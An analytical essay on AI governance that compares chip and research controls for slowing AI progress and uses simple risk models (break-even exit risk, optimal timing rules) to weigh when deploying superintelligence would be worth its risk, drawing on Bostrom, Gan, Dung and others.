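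One contributor to the scenario prefers to restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow improvements in algorithms. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, he guesses that this could buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. A model that needs 1,000 times the permitted computation would be delayed that long only if efficiency improved by no more than 1.3x to 1.6x a year. His guess therefore depends on scarce chips slowing research to about half its historical pace or less.

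### Who decides, and who can cheat?

Under Plan A, the US and China would each be able to cripple the other's AI industry if the deal failed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, objects that the two countries would have no procedure for settling disagreements before that point. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning after release. The American president wants to ban it, and he and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at risk on such terms. Experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun, whereas radar can show both sides that a nuclear missile is in the air.

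Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose, and that open research and mutual deterrence would be better than the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. The critic also thinks China might not feel far enough behind to want a deal. Kokotajlo agreed that this would weaken the argument, though a smaller lead would give the US more reason to want a deal.

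The disagreement over publishing is harder to settle. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants governments to restrict advanced research to people with security clearance, so that nobody publishes an algorithm that can produce a superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech is generally bad and would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but he was open to it if governments could limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't preserve the deal, because even if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Inspecting data centres no longer reveals what either side is doing once a dangerous system needs few chips.

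Arms control agreements have varied in how long they lasted. Alexander notes that the main US–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START and New START, lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and 21% of lasting thirty. MIRI's longer halt would therefore need a more durable agreement than Plan A would, as well as tighter controls.

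Neither proposal is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with transparency and other measures that build trust. Plan A puts the chance of something like its plan happening at 5–20%. If it did happen, Kokotajlo would still expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### The cost of tightening controls every year

A control that tightens each year reaches more people each year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored data centres has to fall to about five after one year, less than one after three, and a fifth of one after four. A high-end gaming card has roughly the power of a fifth of an H100, so a rule that first applied to companies with half a million dollars' worth of chips would by then apply to home gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer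 computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is a large part of their case for restricting research instead.

Restricting research would also limit civil liberties. Governments would have to question scientists and decide what they may teach or publish. As useful experiments get cheaper, more people could do the prohibited work at home, so the authorities would have to watch more than the few thousand experts they started with. Alexander thinks completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms could require measures that seem authoritarian or slower economic growth, which is one reason he wants Plan A to finish within a few decades.

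Plan A would make surveillance easier in another way. Inspectors need access to what the chips are doing, and in the scenario nearly all business, engineering and politics depends on AI. According to the critique, the plan guarantees that providers keep no record of users' requests on at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide, but allows up to a million times as much computing without that protection. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

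Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have leading systems and the public would know less about them. He was willing to protect a much larger share of private use. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for their agreement. Without it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the first superintelligence, and they think narrow powers and international oversight could limit abuse of the controls. Both replies compare the controls with a very bad alternative, so they will persuade few people who doubt that superintelligence is near, though those people would also have to live under the controls.

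The politics may also get harder as the controls succeed. Voters and companies would give up more each year, while the main benefit would be the absence of a disaster. The reward for breaking the agreement would also grow, because each improvement in efficiency would let a cheat do more with the same chips. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can tighten the thresholds alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. If it lapses, the old limit returns, and the models that people can train under it keep getting more capable.

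## How the path of the hazard changes the case for a one-time exit

A government that has to tighten its controls every year will eventually ask how much one-time risk it should accept to end the problem. If the only alternative is never to exit, people should accept a much riskier exit when the hazard will keep rising than when it will stay flat. The rise has less effect on when they should exit, which many people who argue for hurrying overlook.

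### The break-even exit risk

Write q for the exit risk, S_manage for the chance of surviving a period under management, and S_after for the chance of surviving the same period once an exit has succeeded. Someone who exits now survives the period with a chance of (1 − q) × S_after. The two strategies are equally good when this equals S_manage, which gives

q = 1 − S_manage / S_after

This value of q is the *break-even exit risk*. If a successful exit removes the hazard completely, S_after is 1, and the break-even is simply the chance of a catastrophe under management. The table covers 50 years and starts from a hazard of 0.5% a year in every row. (The yearly changes are continuously compounded.)

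| Hazard under management | Hazard in year 50 | Cumulative risk | Break-even if exit removes the hazard | Break-even if 0.1% a year remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% a year | 0.04% | 0.09 | 9% | 4% |
| Flat | 0.5% | 0.25 | 22% | 18% |
| Rises 5% a year, capped at 2% | 2% | 0.75 | 53% | 50% |
| Rises 5% a year throughout | 6.1% | 1.12 | 67% | 66% |

The highest exit risk worth accepting is more than seven times as high for someone who expects the hazard to rise throughout as for someone who expects it to fall. If the hazard instead levels off once everyone who might misuse a capability has it, this break-even risk drops from 67% to 53%.

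A rise of 5% a year is slow compared with the earlier invented case, in which spreading access doubles the hazard every two years. If the hazard in that case also starts at 0.5%, the break-even is 36% over ten years and nearly 100% over twenty.

The length of the period matters as much as the path. Over 20 years, the figures in the table's four rows would range only from 6% to 16%, so people who disagree about the path could still agree about the exit. Over a century, they would range from 9% to almost 100%.

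The last column assumes that a successful exit still leaves some danger. A remaining hazard of 0.1% a year reduces the cumulative risk that the exit avoids over 50 years by 0.05. This hardly matters if the managed hazard is rising steeply, but it halves the break-even if the hazard is falling. The falling hazard drops below 0.1% after about 32 years, and over a century management carries as much risk as life after the exit. The break-even is then zero, so even an exit that was certain to succeed would gain nothing.

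The formula counts only survival, so an exit that leaves one person in control of everyone else would count as a success, just as one that ends poverty and disease would.

### When to exit

Suppose an exit today would carry a 50% risk. Someone who expects the hazard to rise 5% a year for 50 years would do better to exit today than never, because never exiting would carry a 67% risk. If safety research is making the exit less dangerous, they would do better still to wait.

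Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom describes as a minimalist timing model, can be used to work out how long to wait before deploying a superintelligence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.) In the model, people face a hazard h until deployment. The danger then ends permanently if the superintelligence's goals are good, and humanity dies out if they are bad. The only aim is to maximise the chance of a good outcome.

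Write S(t) for the chance of surviving until year t, and a(t) for the chance that an exit in year t goes well. The chance of a good outcome is

W(t) = S(t) × a(t)

Because W is a product, its growth rate is the growth rate of a minus the hazard. Waiting therefore helps as long as

a′(t) / a(t) > h(t)

where a′ is the yearly increase in a. In words, people should wait while the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe exit exceeds the current hazard.

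Now let the exit risk start at 50% and shrink by 10% a year. In the first year it falls to about 45%, so the chance of a safe exit rises from 50% to 55%, a gain of about a tenth. The wait costs a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, which is a bargain. By year 20 the exit risk is under 7%, and another year of research raises the chance of a safe exit by only 0.7%. A few years later the gain no longer covers the hazard. If r is the rate at which the exit risk shrinks, here 0.1, people should exit when the exit risk has fallen to

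q = h / (h + r)

With a flat hazard of 0.5%, the gain equals the hazard after about 23 years, when the exit risk is about 5%. If the hazard rises 5% a year, this happens after about 16 years, when the exit risk is still about 10%.

| Hazard before the exit, starting at 0.5% | Best time to exit | Exit risk then | Chance of surviving both the wait and the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% a year | 46 years | 0.5% | 91% |
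| Flat | 23.5 years | 5% | 85% |
| Rises 5% a year | 16 years | 10% | 80% |
| Doubles every two years | 6 years | 28% | 66% |

An exit today would have a 50% chance of success in every row. If the hazard doubles every two years, management is almost certain to end in catastrophe within two decades. Even then, people should use six of those years to make the exit safer.

A hazard that will rise later is not by itself a reason to exit now, because people can still exit before it rises. Waiting one more year exposes them only to this year's hazard. If that is small, waiting adds little risk, however bad the 2050s may look. In an extreme case, everybody knows that the hazard will jump from 0.5% to 50% a year at the end of year ten. The best plan is to exit just before the jump, when the exit risk has fallen to 18%, which gives a 78% chance of success.

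That plan requires people to know the date of the jump and to be ready. If the jump could come in any year without warning, some of its danger is already part of the current hazard, and the case for an early exit is stronger.

The rule can also give the wrong answer when the danger is temporary. Suppose the hazard is 15% this year, perhaps because of a war, and will then return to 0.5%. This year's hazard exceeds this year's gain of about 10%, so the rule calls for an immediate exit, which has a 50% chance of success. But waiting through the bad year and two more decades gives a 73% chance. The rule only compares one moment with the next, so people also need to check whether a much later date would be better.

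Choosing a slightly wrong exit date lowers the chance of success only a little. If people plan for a flat hazard and exit in year 23, but the hazard turns out to have been rising 5% a year, their chance of success is 76% instead of 80%. Exiting at once would have lowered it by 30 points.

In the falling case, exiting hardly matters. Because cumulative risk stays finite, people who never exit have a 90% chance of surviving forever, against 91% with a perfectly timed exit. A small error in estimating the exit risk would reverse the ranking of the two options.

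### How spread can set a deadline

All this assumes that the exit stays available and only gets safer. But the spread of AI could make the exit harder, because exiting carefully takes time that a leader with close rivals may not have.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that cheap hardware will allow more organisations to join the race, some of them too poor to pay for a safety team, and that small laboratories will be harder for inspectors to detect than large ones.

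A shrinking lead can be added to the timing rule. Split the chance of a safe exit into the chance b that the safety methods work and the chance c that the leader has enough time to apply them:

a = b × c

Growth rates add here too. If c falls by a proportion m each year, people should wait only while

b′ / b > h + m

A shrinking lead has the same effect on timing as a higher current hazard. With a flat hazard of 0.5% and the same safety progress as before, the best time to exit is year 23 if rivals don't reduce c. If they reduce it by 3% a year, the best time moves to between years 6 and 7, when the safety methods still have a 26% chance of failing. Exiting then gives a 59% overall chance of success. Waiting until year 23 would give only a 42% chance, which is lower than the chance from exiting on the first day. If c falls by 10% a year, the best time to exit is immediately.

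The chance to exit may also end abruptly. Suppose that after year eight so many groups will have comparable systems that nobody can carry out a protective exit. By then the exit risk has fallen from 50% to 22%, and people must choose between exiting and managing for good. Over the remaining 42 years of the original period, the break-even exit risk is 19% if the hazard is flat. That is below the 22% they face, so they should keep managing. If the hazard is rising 5% a year, the break-even is 66%, so they should exit. The hazard's later path matters here because people can't wait to see how bad it gets before deciding.

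Even then, the best time to exit is year eight. Waiting before the deadline still improves people's chances as long as the exit is getting safer fast enough to outweigh the hazard and the shrinking lead.

Actual leads are much shorter than eight years. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the example, waiting one year lowers the exit risk only from 50% to 45%. A leader acting alone therefore can't follow the 23-year plan, though an agreement among rivals might allow a longer wait if it lasted. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but that may happen before the exit is safe.

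Rivals may also have different reasons to act. A government might think it has a 5% chance each year of being destroyed in a war. If it cares only about its own survival, it should use 5% as its hazard. The formula then implies that it should exit once the risk of exiting falls to 33%, which takes only four years. Everybody else faces a 0.5% hazard and would have preferred to wait until the risk of exiting fell to 5%. As in the unilateralist's curse, the more groups that can attempt an exit, the more likely the most impatient of them is to choose the date.

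### A rushed exit is one of the hazards

How soon a deadline arrives depends partly on how many people believe in it. If a leader hurries because its rivals are close, the rivals have a reason to hurry too, and the lead shrinks faster. Some of the danger of waiting then comes from other people's attempts to avoid that same danger.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) argues that racing would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and would make technical safety research less likely to work. In the example, racing would raise h and lower r. If racing slowed the yearly fall in exit risk from 10% to 3%, the exit risk in year eight would be 39% instead of 22%. That is still below the break-even for a rising hazard but about twice the break-even for a flat one.

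Dung also doubts that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. This may be the more damaging objection, because an exit works only if it ends the danger from everyone else's systems. If the winner's superintelligence can't stop other countries from building dangerous systems, the old hazard continues. S_after is then as low as S_manage, and the break-even exit risk is zero.

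Dung concludes that cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, is better for every country than racing. This depends on whether cooperation can last.

A race among companies and countries is poor evidence that a quick exit is worth its risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Tan (2025) similarly notes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up, although real options theory, which treats an investment as something the investor can postpone, predicts delay when the technology is extremely uncertain.

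Hurrying could still make sense if other new technologies were about to become more dangerous than AI. For example, a superintelligence built early enough could help people survive engineered pathogens. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers this strategy of changing the order in which technologies arrive, and warns that the lost time for safety research could cancel the benefit. Slowing the other dangerous technologies would be safer, if governments could manage it, because AI researchers would keep that time.

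### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares superintelligence to risky surgery, uses the same kind of reasoning and often favours much earlier launches. It counts only the remaining years of life of people alive now. Its background hazard is mostly death from disease and old age.

Bostrom assumes that people today have 40 years left on average, a hazard of 1/40 or 2.5% a year. With a successful superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and the hazard falls to 1/1,400. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

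(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of universal death below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

He then lets safety improve over time. Write m₀ for the mortality rate before the launch and m₁ for the rate after it. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

q = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

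If m₁ is zero, this formula is the same as the one for Binder's model, with mortality in place of the catastrophe hazard. For an exit risk that starts at 50% and shrinks 10% a year, the launch comes after about nine and a half years with Bostrom's figures, at a risk of 19%. With the 0.5% catastrophe hazard used earlier, it came after about 23 years, at a risk of 5%. Most of the difference comes from counting ordinary deaths as part of the danger that superintelligence would remove.

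This makes the model a poor guide to the effects of spreading AI. Adding a 0.5% catastrophe hazard to the 2.5% mortality rate brings the launch forward by only about a year and a half. If that hazard grew by 5% a year, it would take 32 years to reach the mortality rate.

Bostrom discusses dangers that grow while people wait. Systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, fill the skies with autonomous drones, disrupt politics or help start a major war. They could also improve medicine, but new treatments take years of trials to reach most patients. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall, which is a reason to keep any pause at that stage short. Doubling the mortality rate in his more detailed model makes the best pause somewhat shorter. He also warns of the most extreme form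 of the deadline from spread, in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them.

He advises developers to move quickly until AGI is possible, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them.

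Gan finds less reason to pause late. He considers an 18-month run-up to AI that surpasses top human experts, in which much of the danger comes from the developer's use of its own models. A month's pause is most valuable at the start. After about month 16 it does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the new safety knowledge to protect. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best start is month nine, but the resulting 27% risk is only slightly lower than the 30% from an immediate pause. Bostrom's advice therefore holds only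 if research productivity rises by more than that, or if the period just before deployment is safer than in Gan's scenario.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper on moral grounds, saying that Bostrom ignores future generations and measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. Häggström thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everybody in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

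The objection about future generations changes the result most. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 19% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 19% of people. But if 19% of people died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so. Anyone who cares about that should give much more weight to extinction than to ordinary deaths, which moves them back towards the lower catastrophe hazard and the longer wait.

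Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's whole future, but left it for later work that he says may never appear. He also says the paper doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom sees these caveats as a way to make a bold case and then retreat to a modest one under criticism. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom states the limits openly and even puts "existing people" in the subtitle. Haggstrom's worry about how politicians will read the paper seems more justified, because its comparison to surgery is much easier to remember than its assumptions.

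### Which inputs matter most

Nobody has measured the yearly hazard, the exit risk, or the yearly improvement in safety, so the values in these examples (0.5%, 50%, and 10%) are illustrative. Changing them one at a time shows which would be most useful to know.

The speed of safety progress has the largest effect on the chance of success. The table keeps the hazard flat at 0.5% and starts the exit risk at 50%:

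| Yearly fall in exit risk | Best time to exit | Exit risk then | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Now | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 41 years | 33% | 54% |
| 5% | 34 years | 9% | 77% |
| 10% | 23.5 years | 5% | 85% |
| 30% | 11 years | 2% | 93% |

The wait is longest when progress is fairly slow, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow, and people don't need to wait long when it is very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern with his own inputs.

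With a flat hazard, the chance of success depends on the ratio of the hazard to the speed of safety progress. Halving the hazard to 0.25% therefore has the same effect as doubling the yearly fall in exit risk to 20%. Either change raises the chance of success from 85% to 90%, though people would wait 30 years in the first case and 15 in the second. Raising the starting exit risk from 50% to 90% lowers the chance of success only from 85% to 82%, because six more years of research make up most of the difference.

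More spending may speed up progress. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the usual estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even with no weight given to future generations. The result depends on how effective the spending is.

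The best time to exit also depends on whether the exit risk falls by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion each year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research removes about one percentage point. At that rate, the yearly gain from waiting never drops below 1%, so a flat hazard of 0.5% would justify waiting the full 50 years, until the exit risk reaches zero. If the hazard instead rises 5% a year from 0.5%, the best time to exit is after about 21 years, at a risk of 29%. The hazard's path makes much more difference here than it did when the exit risk shrank by 10% a year.

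The same paper puts the yearly risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at only 0.003%, about 300 times smaller than the gain from a year of research. Adding its estimate of 8% a century for other new technologies, spread evenly over the years, still gives a total below 0.1% a year. Waiting is easy to justify on those figures. An early exit is justified only if the current hazard is far above the paper's estimates, safety progress is very slow, or exit is about to become much harder.

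Value judgments can outweigh all of these factors. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with a 3% discount rate and fairly strong risk aversion should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.0028% in return for economic growth of 30% a year. With weaker risk aversion, the planner would accept far more. Bostrom's simplest model allows a risk of up to 97% because it assumes people could gain another 1,400 years of life and counts each of those years as equally valuable. The break-even exit risk avoids this dispute by counting only survival, so it can't show how much risk to accept for a better life.
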